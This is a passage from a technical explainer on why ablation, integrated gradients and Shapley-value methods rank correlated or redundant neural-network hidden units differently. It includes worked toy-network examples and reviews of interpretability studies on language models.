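# Ranking hidden units that are correlated or redundant: why SHAP, integrated gradients and ablation disagree

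## Hidden units, redundancy and what a ranking claims

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, whose components are called hidden units. A hidden unit can be a neuron, which produces a single number; a convolutional filter, which slides a small pattern detector across an image; or an attention head, which carries information from earlier words in a text to later ones. A researcher can read or overwrite the value of any hidden unit while the network runs.

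Attribution methods score each hidden unit by how much it contributes to a chosen output. Researchers then rank the units by score and treat the top ones as the part of the network that matters for the behaviour. Ablation replaces a unit's value and records how the output changes. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to the unit along a path from a neutral value to the actual one. Shapley values, which the SHAP software package estimates, average a unit's contribution over every order in which the units could join the computation. These methods can rank units differently for the same network and input. A main reason is that several units often carry the same information, or can substitute for one another, and the methods split the credit between them differently.

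### From an activation to a ranking

A unit's activation is the value it produces on a given input. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) writes the activation of a neuron in a language model's feed-forward layers, also called multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, as σ(w·x + b). The list of numbers the layer receives is x, the neuron's learned weights are w, b is a learned offset, and σ is a fixed curve that passes large positive values and squashes negative ones towards zero. The neuron multiplies its activation by a second set of learned weights and adds the result to the input to later layers. GPT-2 medium, a fairly small model by current standards, has 98,304 such neurons.

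Methods for scoring hidden units follow nearly the same steps. They choose an output, define what it means for a unit to be absent, measure how the output differs when the unit is present and when it is absent, and sort the units by that difference.

The output has to be a number, such as the probability of the next word or the difference between the scores of a right and a wrong answer. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the example of a model that is given "The manager" and must score "is" higher than "are".

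Absence is harder to define, because the unit's activation has to be replaced with another value, called the reference value. This can be zero, the unit's mean activation over ordinary text, a constant fitted for the purpose, or the unit's activation on another input, such as "The managers". Mueller notes that researchers generally do not consider zero a principled choice unless it is the unit's resting value. The choice of reference value can determine the whole result. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 5 on every input and the output adds it in, the neuron contributes 5 when the reference value is zero but nothing when it is the neuron's mean.

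Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used the whole recipe in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. For each of ten million prompts, their output was the log-probability that the language model Llama-3.1-8B assigned to its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). They scored every MLP neuron by the size of its activation times the output's gradient with respect to that activation, and kept the five highest in each layer. That product estimates, to first order, how much the output would change if the activation fell to zero, so the method uses a reference value of zero even though the formula doesn't show one.

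### Correlated units and redundant units

Two units are correlated when their activations vary together over a set of inputs. They are redundant when either can make up for the loss of the other in producing the output. People often confuse the two properties, but neither implies the other.

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) shows how to construct units that are correlated but not redundant. Suppose a neuron with activation u and an output weight of 2 is replaced by two exact copies with output weights of 51 and −49. The copies are perfectly correlated, and together they contribute 51u − 49u = 2u, the same as the original neuron. But neither copy is redundant, because removing the first changes the contribution to −49u and removing the second changes it to 51u.

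Neurons can be redundant without being correlated. Suppose two neurons, A and B, are each either 0 or 1, and the output is A + B, capped at 1. If the pair takes the values (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) on four equally common inputs, the correlation between A and B is zero. On the last input, either neuron is enough. The output stays at 1 if only one of them is removed, and drops to 0 if both are. A backup unit, which contributes little until another unit is removed, can be a more extreme case. If its activation is zero on all ordinary inputs, correlation analysis on those inputs cannot link it to the unit it replaces.

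The term "redundant" can be misleading here because Casper and colleagues use it for a unit whose activation is a linear combination of other units' activations, which is closer to correlation in the sense above. They call a unit "prunable" if removing it barely changes the output. Prunable units include those whose function another unit can perform, as well as idle units whose outgoing weights are zero. An ablation score near zero therefore isn't enough to tell whether a unit has a backup or is idle.

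The distinction also matters outside constructed examples. Casper and colleagues widened AlexNet image classifiers under initialisations that differed only in the variance of the random weights. Under one, the wider networks became much more resistant to random ablation while correlations between units rose only slightly. Under another, correlations rose a lot and resistance grew much less.

### How common both are

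Neurons in pretrained language models carry a lot of overlapping information. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) recorded the activations of all 9,984 neurons in the language model BERT on about 44,000 tokens of text. (A neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's output, with 768 in each of 13 layers.) They grouped neurons with correlated activations and kept one at random from each group. This let them discard 85% of the neurons in BERT, and 92% in XLNet, a model of similar size, without lowering average accuracy across eleven language tasks. With a stricter grouping, about 95% of the groups lay within a single layer or in adjacent layers.

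The grouping behind the 85% figure was loose. It allowed distances of up to 0.7, where distance is one minus the absolute correlation, so neurons in the same group might correlate at only about 0.3. Dalvi and colleagues then trained new classifiers on the surviving neurons. Their results are good evidence that one can recover most of the task-relevant information from a small share of the neurons. But they did not run BERT itself with the other neurons missing, so the results don't establish whether its later layers would still perform well.

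Near-duplicates are much rarer, and their number depends heavily on the model. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) found 907,352 pairs of MLP neurons with an absolute correlation of at least 0.8 in the first, middle and last blocks of Phi-2, and 21,644 in those of Llama-2-7B. Both counts are small compared with the number of possible pairs, which is about 60 million in a single Llama-2-7B layer of 11,008 neurons. Correlation can also be spread over a group of neurons without any two being near-duplicates. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reports that neurons tied to rare words in the Pythia models occupy fewer effective dimensions per neuron (0.72 to 0.79) than random neurons do (0.88 to 0.89), so the rare-word neurons' activations are more linearly dependent.

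Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, describe last-layer neurons as highly correlated and therefore the hardest to interpret. They infer this from how ranking methods behave. On the last layer, methods that favour a few sharply predictive neurons agreed less with other methods, while a method that spreads weight over correlated neurons held up well in two of the three models. This pattern is consistent with strong correlation, but is weaker evidence than a direct count of correlated neurons.

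Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, tested directly whether image classifiers can do without most of the neurons in their last hidden layer. They kept a random subset of these neurons, set the rest to zero and did no retraining. In a network with 512 such neurons, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, about 100 random ones were enough to keep accuracy on the training images near 100%. Since almost any 100 would do, it is hard to see what a strict ranking of the 512 could mean. The effect appeared only in sufficiently wide networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) until they made no errors on the training data.

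Shilov and colleagues found redundancy among six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing the six, with nearly every other MLP neuron in those layers already ablated. They measured damage by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities do not change. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any single one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed.

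The strongest of these six neurons, in layer 14, lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68 when it works alone, but removing it from the full group barely changes the divergence. It therefore ranks first if the score is how much a neuron lowers the divergence by itself, and practically ties with the other five if the score is how much removing it raises the divergence. Sorting by the second score still puts the six in some order, based on differences of about 0.01. Some groups of neurons are not redundant in this way. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

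Readers tend to infer that intervening on the top-ranked units produces the effect, that the behaviour fails without them, and that no other set of units would do the same. Some of these claims can be true when others are not. Earlier work had used a sparse probe, a classifier that relies on a few neurons, to identify "hallucination neurons" in language models. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeats this method on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The detection result replicates, and interventions on the selected neurons have larger effects than interventions on random neurons from the same layers. However, the diagnostic tests indicate that the selected neurons are not uniquely localised. This is unsurprising if units are correlated, because once a sparse probe has selected one of them, the others add little to its predictions.

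### Four sources of disagreement

Two rankings can differ because of the method, the reference value, the data sample or the training seed. Discussions of "unstable" attributions often conflate these causes.

Changing the method applies a different formula to the same network and inputs, as with the layer-14 neuron above, so rerunning either calculation won't remove the mismatch. Changing the reference value keeps the formula but alters what "absent" means, as with the neuron stuck at 5. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement between methods to choices like these, which users rarely see and papers often leave unstated. Their survey covers input features, such as pixels or table columns, but anyone scoring hidden units also has to decide what "absent" means.

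A ranking depends on the data sample because most rankings average over many inputs, and a unit can matter much more on some inputs than on others. Shilov and colleagues found that removing their six neurons ruined most predictions after "an" but barely affected stock phrases such as "to give you an example", so the neurons' average score depends on how common stock phrases are in the sample. More data of the same kind will reduce the random variation in that score, but not the differences caused by sampling different kinds of text.

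The training seed differs from the others because changing it produces a new network, usually with similar accuracy. The seed sets the random weights from which training starts. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function the network computes unchanged, so "neuron 212" is just a position in a file. Neuron 212 in one network therefore has no particular correspondence to neuron 212 in a network retrained with another seed.

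Researchers can try to match units by what they respond to. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, correlated neurons across separately trained translation models and ranked each neuron by how strongly it correlated with its best match in another model. Erasing the top 10% of neurons in that ranking lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for the bottom 10%. Neurons with counterparts in other models therefore seem to matter more.

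Most neurons, however, have no close counterpart in networks trained from a different seed. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 networks that differed only in their seed, over 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they took its best correlation with a neuron in each other network, subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing the neurons of a layer, and averaged the results. This measure exceeded 0.5 for 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3%) and about 4% of those in GPT-2 small, though they concede that no principled threshold exists. In a follow-up on GPT-2 small, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found 5.7% at a threshold of 0.5 and 11.3% at 0.4.

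The networks may still have much in common at a coarser level. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that represent activations as combinations of learned features. Many individual features did not reappear under a new seed, but the low-dimensional space they spanned did. This result is only suggestive for hidden units, because it concerns features learned by the autoencoders rather than the units themselves.

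Disagreement between retrained networks therefore differs in kind from disagreement within one network. If two methods rank the same neuron third and fortieth, they are still scoring the same neuron. Comparing rankings across seeds requires first matching the units of one network to those of the other, so a difference in rank may reflect a bad match or a unit that has no counterpart. Each ranking could be right about its own network even if the two networks have no units in common.

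### Comparing two rankings

Two measures of agreement recur in this literature. Spearman correlation compares the positions of all units in two rankings. With n units and no ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a unit's two positions. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union (IoU), looks only at membership of two sets, usually the top few units of each ranking: the number of units in both sets, divided by the number in either.

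Take ten units, A to J, and two rankings that differ only near the top:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | A | B | C | D | E, F, G, H, I, J |
| Ranking 2 | C | D | A | B | E, F, G, H, I, J |

Four units move by two places each, so Σd² = 16 and ρ = 1 − 96/990, or about 0.90. Most people would call that strong agreement. But the top two units are A and B in one ranking and C and D in the other, so their Jaccard overlap is 0. The overlap is 0.5 for the top three and 1 for the top four. Readers can't see how much the overlap depends on the cut-off if a paper reports only one.

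The gap widens in larger layers. If the top ten units in a layer of 1,000 swap places as a block with the next ten, and the other 980 stay where they are, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.99999, but their top-ten lists share no units. Spearman correlation gives a move of ten places the same weight at the tail of the list as at the head, although readers mostly look at the head.

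Low Spearman correlations occur in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods for input features on four tasks, in which the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For hidden units, researchers often keep only the top of each list because they consider the order lower down mostly noise. Fan and colleagues point out that ordinary rank correlation does not apply directly to these shortened lists, because they contain different units, and use Jaccard overlap instead. Jaccard overlap should be compared with the value expected by chance. Two random sets of 50 neurons from a layer of 768 share about three neurons on average, a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.03.

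## A four-unit network on which the methods disagree

Consider the last hidden layer of a small network. It has four neurons, A, B, C and D, and the output is

F = min(1, A + B) + 0.7C + 0·D.

In the data, A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and B always equals A. C is also 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of A, and D always equals C. The input to be explained sets all four neurons to 1, so the output is 1.7.

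A and B are both correlated and redundant. C and D are only correlated, since D's output weight is zero.

The capped term, min(1, A + B), can occur in real networks because it equals 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B). ReLU is a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used the same capped sum to show how attribution can miss saturated inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built it from two attention heads in a one-layer transformer. Much of the work below concerns input features, but the arithmetic is the same for a layer of hidden units.

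### Removing one neuron at a time

Under zero ablation, A scores 0 because B keeps the capped term at 1 when A is set to 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. C scores 0.7 and D scores 0. Ablating A and B together lowers the output by 1.0, which is more than ablating C does.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe results like A's as underestimating importance. Whether that is fair depends on what the score is for. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that removing a unit tests whether it is necessary, while restoring it to a network in which the other units are disrupted tests whether it is sufficient. If all four neurons start at 0, restoring either A or B alone raises the output by 1.0, restoring C alone raises it by 0.7, and restoring D alone has no effect. A and B therefore rank highest when units are restored but tie with the useless D when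 units are removed.

Automated searches for circuits (subsets of units and connections that carry a behaviour) run into the same problem. Chen and colleagues tried three of them on their two attention heads:

- ACDC removes connections one by one and makes a removal permanent if the output barely changes. It kept only one of the heads, and which one depended on the search order.
- EdgePruning learns which connections to keep. It also kept one head, which depended on how the learning was initialised.
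- EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each connection while all the others stay in place. It found neither head.

All three methods found both heads when Chen and colleagues had them restore activations instead of removing them.

The effect is weaker when the copies are imperfect. In a synthetic test in *TempShap* (2026), two inputs were equally noisy copies of one signal. Removing them one at a time credited the pair with about half of their joint contribution, whereas it credits A and B with none of theirs. Presumably two noisy copies predict the signal better than one, so removing either still makes the prediction somewhat worse.

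Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a similar pattern in small transformers trained to sort numbers. Some attention heads and MLP layers had large weight gradients but little effect when ablated individually. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Part of this gap would appear even without redundancy, because the joint ablation removes several components at once. The drop from joint ablation ranged from 10 to 73 points across ten training seeds.

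### Sharing the credit from a zero reference

Shapley values average each neuron's contribution over every order in which the neurons can be added. With a zero reference, adding a neuron switches it from 0 to its actual activation. A adds 1 to the output in the half of the orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other half, so it scores 0.5, the average of its restoration score of 1 and its ablation score of 0. B also scores 0.5. C scores 0.7 and D scores 0 because they add the same amount in every order.

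Integrated gradients (IG) follows a single path along which all the neurons grow together. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it by a formula which, for neuron i with activation aᵢ and a reference value of zero, becomes

IGᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ (αa) dα.

Here a is the list of all four activations, and α runs from 0 (the whole layer at zero) to 1 (the actual input). The capped term equals 2α until α reaches 0.5, then stays at 1. Its gradient with respect to A is therefore 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so A scores 0.5. B also scores 0.5, C scores 0.7 and D scores 0.

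The IG scores match the Shapley scores exactly, and both sets add up to 1.7, the difference between the output on this input and the output with the layer set to zero. The four ablation scores add up to 0.7.

The gradient at the actual input would have missed A and B, because the capped term is flat there. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), which extends IG to hidden units, gives a one-neuron example of this problem, in which a hidden neuron has activation 2x and its effect on the output saturates at 1. At x = 1 the output's gradient with respect to the neuron is zero, so multiplying gradient by activation gives the neuron no credit, but integrating along the path from x = 0 gives it a score of 1.

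A score of 0.5 for A doesn't show that A is redundant. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) considers two interchangeable models, either of which is enough to earn the full value of 1. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2 even though the other could fully replace it, and the paper concludes that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy. Similarly, if the network had a fifth neuron, E, that was also at 1 and added 0.5E to the output, E would score 0.5 just like A. But removing E would lower the output by 0.5, while removing A would leave it unchanged. Ablation would therefore distinguish A from E, but it doesn't distinguish A from D, as Shapley values do.

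### Filling in absent neurons from the data

Absent neurons can also take values from the data instead of zero. The scores then add up to the output on this input minus the average output. The capped term averages 0.5 over the data and 0.7C averages 0.35, so the average output is 0.85. The output on this input is 1.7, so the scores add up to 0.85.

Interventional Shapley values fill in absent neurons with values from the data, ignoring the values of the present ones. If A and B are both absent, their values are drawn together, as two zeros or two ones, and the capped term averages 0.5. Once either is present at 1, the capped term is 1 whatever the other's value. A therefore adds 0.5 if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after, which averages to a score of 0.25. B also scores 0.25, C scores 0.35 and D scores 0. These scores are half of those with a zero reference, so the ranking is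 the same.

These numbers depend on drawing absent neurons jointly. If A and B came from separate coin flips, the capped term would average 0.75 when both were absent, and each would score only 0.125. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives a similar example in which the product of two identical coins averages 0.5 when the coins are drawn jointly and 0.25 when they are drawn separately.

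Conditional Shapley values fill in absent neurons from their distribution in the data, given the values of the present ones. A and B still score 0.25 each. But C is always 1 in the data when D is 1, so adding D before C raises the expected value of 0.7C from 0.35 to 0.7. Adding D after C changes nothing. D's score is the average over the two orders, 0.175, and C gets the same score by the same reasoning. A and B now rank above C, and D ties with C although the output does not use D.

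Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example with the same structure to argue against conditional values. Their model reads one coin and ignores an identical copy, yet the copy receives 0.25 when both are at 1. They explain that this only appears to break the Shapley rule that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. The rule applies to the function that gives each set of present units a value, and the ignored copy affects that function because it predicts the coin the model reads.

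D's share depends on how well it predicts C. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives the conditional values for a linear model with two correlated features. If C and D have a correlation of ρ, the formula gives D a share of 0.175ρ and C a share of 0.35 − 0.175ρ, so C falls below A and B only when ρ is above about 0.57. C would return to 0.35, and to first place, if the researcher left D, which does nothing, off the list of neurons to score.

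Conditional values do have the advantage of ignoring combinations of activations that never occur. Suppose a second network computes A + 0.7C. Its output equals F on every input in the data, so its conditional scores match the first network's. Every other method here would give B zero, because they all test states in which A and B differ or change separately. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, describe the general trade-off, which is that interventional values can change with behaviour outside the data, while conditional values can give similar credit to two correlated features when the model uses only one.

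### Halving one of the redundant neurons

IG and zero-reference Shapley values have agreed so far, but they differ if B is 0.5 on the explained input while the other neurons stay at 1. The output stays at 1.7 because A + B is still above the cap.

Ablating A now lowers the capped term to 0.5, so A scores 0.5. B scores 0 and C scores 0.7. Under Shapley values, A adds 1 if it joins before B and 0.5 if it joins after, which averages 0.75. B adds 0.5 or nothing, which averages 0.25. On the IG path, the capped term is 1.5α, which reaches the cap when α is 2/3. A therefore scores 1 × 2/3, or 0.667, and B scores 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.333. C scores 0.7 under both Shapley values and IG, so it ranks first under IG but second to A under Shapley values.

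Shapley values and IG both use zero as the reference value and divide the same total of 1.7. They differ only in that, to get from zero to the actual input, Shapley values switch on whole neurons one at a time, whereas IG raises them all gradually.

If we split A into ten slices of 0.1 and B into five, then add the fifteen slices in random order, the first ten fill the capped term and the last five add nothing. Each slice therefore has a 2/3 chance of adding its 0.1. On average, A's slices add 0.667 in total and B's add 0.333, which equal their IG scores. Sundararajan and Najmi show that, for smooth functions, Shapley values on ever finer slices approach IG.

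The 2:1 split follows from a property they call proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the units and the reference is zero, each unit's credit is proportional to its activation. Shapley values lack this property and split the credit 3:1.

Neither split is clearly better. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced IG, discuss the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, where IG gives all the credit to x₁ and Shapley values give half to each input. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". In the four-unit network, the two scores for A are only 0.083 apart, but C's score lies between them, so the two methods rank A and C in opposite orders.

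### The scores side by side

The rows with B at 0.5 include only the methods that use a zero reference. The data contain no input with B at 0.5, so the conditional value is undefined there.

| | Zero ablation | Integrated gradients | Zero-reference Shapley | Interventional Shapley | Conditional Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1: A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All at 1: B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
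| All at 1: C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| All at 1: D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Top unit | C | C | C | C | A and B |
| B at 0.5: A | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | – | – |
| B at 0.5: B | 0 | 0.333 | 0.25 | – | – |
| B at 0.5: C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | – | – |
| B at 0.5: D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Top unit | C | C | A | – | – |

Each column answers a different question:

- Zero ablation: how far does the output fall if this neuron alone goes to zero?
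- Integrated gradients: how much of the output's rise comes through this neuron as the whole layer grows from zero in proportion?
- Zero-reference Shapley: how much does this neuron add, on average, when neurons switch on from zero one at a time in random order?
- Interventional Shapley: how much does fixing this neuron at its actual value change the average output, when the neurons not yet fixed keep varying as they do in the data?
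- Conditional Shapley: how much does learning this neuron's value change the output one would expect from the data?

All of these scores are calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey call this "disagreement without error" and show that it can arise within a single method. For the product x₁x₂ with both inputs at 1, IG gives each input 1/2 if the reference is (0, 0), but gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1 if the reference is (1, 0).

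Even for ablation alone, one ranking of these neurons cannot capture everything. When all four are at 1, the most damaging single neuron to remove is C, but the most damaging pair is A and B. A ranking that correctly puts C first therefore cannot have A and B as its top two.

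## The case for ablation: remove the unit and see what changes

In the four-unit network with all neurons at 1, zero ablation was the only method that gave A and B no credit, even though the capped term needs at least one of them. Researchers who favour ablation can defend that score by arguing that a unit matters for an output if the output would be different without it. This is a causal claim, so the way to test it is to change the unit in the running network and look at the output. By that test, neither A nor B matters on its own.

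*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) summarizes ablation as "Remove the head and measure what changes" and stresses that this is intervention rather than observation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even researchers who find features by correlational methods often use interventions as the final test of whether those features matter.

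Ranking units by their activity, without ablating them, can be misleading. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) measured how selectively each unit in several image classifiers responded to one class of image, and then ablated the units. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective filters tended to do less damage. Redundancy may explain part of this mismatch, because ablating a highly selective unit does little damage if another unit can substitute for it.

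### Measuring the effect

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the effect of ablating a unit as a gap in performance between the full network and the network without the unit. For unit i, it amounts to

Δᵢ = E[ L( M(x; aᵢ ← r), M(x) ) ].

M(x) is the network's normal output on input x, and M(x; aᵢ ← r) is its output when the reference value r replaces the unit's activation. L measures how far apart the two outputs are, for instance by KL divergence, and E averages over inputs. Some researchers instead compare the ablated output with the correct answer, which can give a different score. For example, a unit that adds noise may change the predictions without making them better or worse on average. Its score is then near zero under this comparison, even though it is positive when the ablated output is compared with the normal one.

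To calculate Δᵢ, a researcher runs the network as usual up to the unit, overwrites the unit's activation, and recomputes everything after it. Later units respond to the change, so the score includes indirect effects and any self-repair.

When the new activation comes from running the same network on another input, the method is usually called activation patching. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 small must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". A researcher can run the same sentence with other names, save an attention head's activation, and patch it into the original run. If the preference for "Mary" over "John" shrinks, the head was carrying information about the names. The researcher can also patch a single connection between two components, so that only one later component receives the altered value.

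Exact ablation needs a separate run for every unit. That is manageable for the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, but takes a lot of compute for the 98,304 MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium.

### Four reference values

Zero ablation deletes everything the unit carries, including information that is the same on every input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show why this matters with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program to calculate what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its attention heads receives a connection from the input but uses only the position of each character, which does not vary between inputs. Zeroing the connection destroys the position information and makes the connection look essential, while patching in an activation from another input preserves that information and makes the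 connection look useless. Zero can also be far from the unit's usual activations if these are not centred on zero.

Mean ablation removes only the part of a unit's activation that varies across the chosen dataset. The mean is the constant with the smallest average squared distance from the unit's activations, though the unit may never take that value. The mean can also leak information. Li and Janson calculated a separate mean for each position in the sentence and noticed that only the longest prompts reach the last positions, so a mean taken there would help to identify the prompt. They pooled the later positions to avoid this.

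Resample ablation replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another input drawn at random. This also keeps the part of the activation that is constant across inputs, and it only inserts values that the unit actually produces. However, the inserted value carries information specific to that other input.

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant that does the least damage:

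r* = argminᵣ E[ L( M(x; aᵢ ← r), M(x) ) ].

r* has no closed formula, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any of them. It can end up far from the unit's natural activations, because the fitting depends only on the output.

No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower Δ than r*. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage cannot be less than that of the best constant in the mixture. Li and Janson use this to separate "deletion", the damage from losing the unit's information, from "spoofing", the damage from feeding false information to later layers. Zero, mean and resample ablation remove no more information about the input than optimal ablation does, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage to spoofing.

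They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is missing, a sensible output gives each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from the original output is about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite.

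The choice of reference value can change the ranking even in the four-unit network. The table gives Δ for each neuron, measured as the average squared change in F over the data. (The ablation scores in the previous section were for a single input.)

| Reference value | A | B | C | D | Top unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.245 | 0 | C |
| Mean | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.1225 | 0 | A and B |
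| Resample | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0 | A and B |
| Optimal | 0 | 0 | 0.1225 | 0 | C |

A's score under mean and resample ablation comes entirely from inputs on which A and B are both 0. Replacing A with 0.5 or 1 on those inputs raises the capped term when it should be 0. The whole score is spoofing, because replacing A with its best constant, 0, does no damage. The best constant for C is its mean, 0.5. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant whenever the later computation is linear in the unit and the loss is the squared difference.

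The margins between A and C are small because C's output weight of 0.7 is close to the value at which their ranking would flip. With any smaller weight, A and B would lead by more under mean and resample ablation, while C would still lead under zero and optimal ablation.

### Averaging activations and averaging effects

Mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the network once. Resample ablation, repeated over many draws, runs the network for each activation and then averages the effects. The two methods give the same average change in output if everything after the unit is linear, but otherwise they can differ a lot.

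Suppose all four neurons are at 1 and a researcher ablates A and B together. Mean ablation sets both to 0.5, and the capped term is min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the pair appears to have no effect. Resample ablation takes both values from the same randomly chosen input. Half of the time both are 1 and nothing changes, and the other half both are 0 and the output falls by 1, so the average drop is 0.5. Mean ablation misses this drop because it makes both neurons half-active, which never happens in the data, and their sum still reaches the cap.

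### Combinations that never occur

Another problem with ablating one of two correlated units is that its partner stays unchanged. B always equals A in the data, so setting A to 0 while B is 1 creates an off-distribution state, even though each activation is normal on its own. Resampling A does the same whenever the new value differs from the old one.

Grant and colleagues give a geometric version of this. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius r. If one unit takes its value from the rightmost point of the disc and the other from the topmost point, the combination lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that exhaustive patching must eventually produce states outside the natural region for every shape except a box aligned with the axes, where any value of one unit can occur with any value of the other.

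Li and Janson point out that in real networks, a neuron's activation can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any intervention on a single neuron is off-distribution. Because this objection applies so widely, they don't consider it enough to reject a score, and ask instead whether the replacement passes misleading information to later layers. An unusual combination of activations does no harm if later layers treat it like the original one, while an ordinary activation taken from another input can do a lot.

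Grant and colleagues similarly call an off-distribution state harmless if later layers ignore the difference, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways the network does not normally use. A pernicious state can let an intervention produce exactly the expected change for the wrong reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can tell these cases apart. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt but could activate when an intervention produced unusual activations. Distance from natural activations, the obvious warning sign, did not show which of the interventions that gave the expected answer had used a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance in all four models. An intervention therefore can't be trusted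 just because it stays close to natural activations.

The results for the unmodified models are more encouraging for ablation. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure reached about 30% on one task, but only for interventions that Liu and Chen optimised while excluding the directions known to matter. Their interventions also changed a layer's whole activation vector or a direction within it, not a single unit. The main weakness is that their test was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, which can happen when one unit of a correlated pair is changed without the other.

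### How much the scores depend on the reference value

In 2024, Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They compared the results with those from patching in activations from the same sentence with different names, which they considered the best existing measure of the effect of deleting a component. The Spearman correlation with this measure was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

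For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. If Li and Janson's reasoning is right, most of a typical component's score under the older methods came from spoofing. The high correlation with patching is weaker evidence, because patching is not a ground truth. Li and Janson also concede that a fitted constant may bring out mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task, especially when several routes lead to the same answer.

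Miller and colleagues looked at whole circuits. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the original behaviour survives. The best-known circuit for IOI had a score of 87%, meaning that it preserved 87% of the network's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Its discoverers had mean-ablated whole components at particular positions in the sentence. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and varied the test:

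- Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially, in one version to a median well above 100%.
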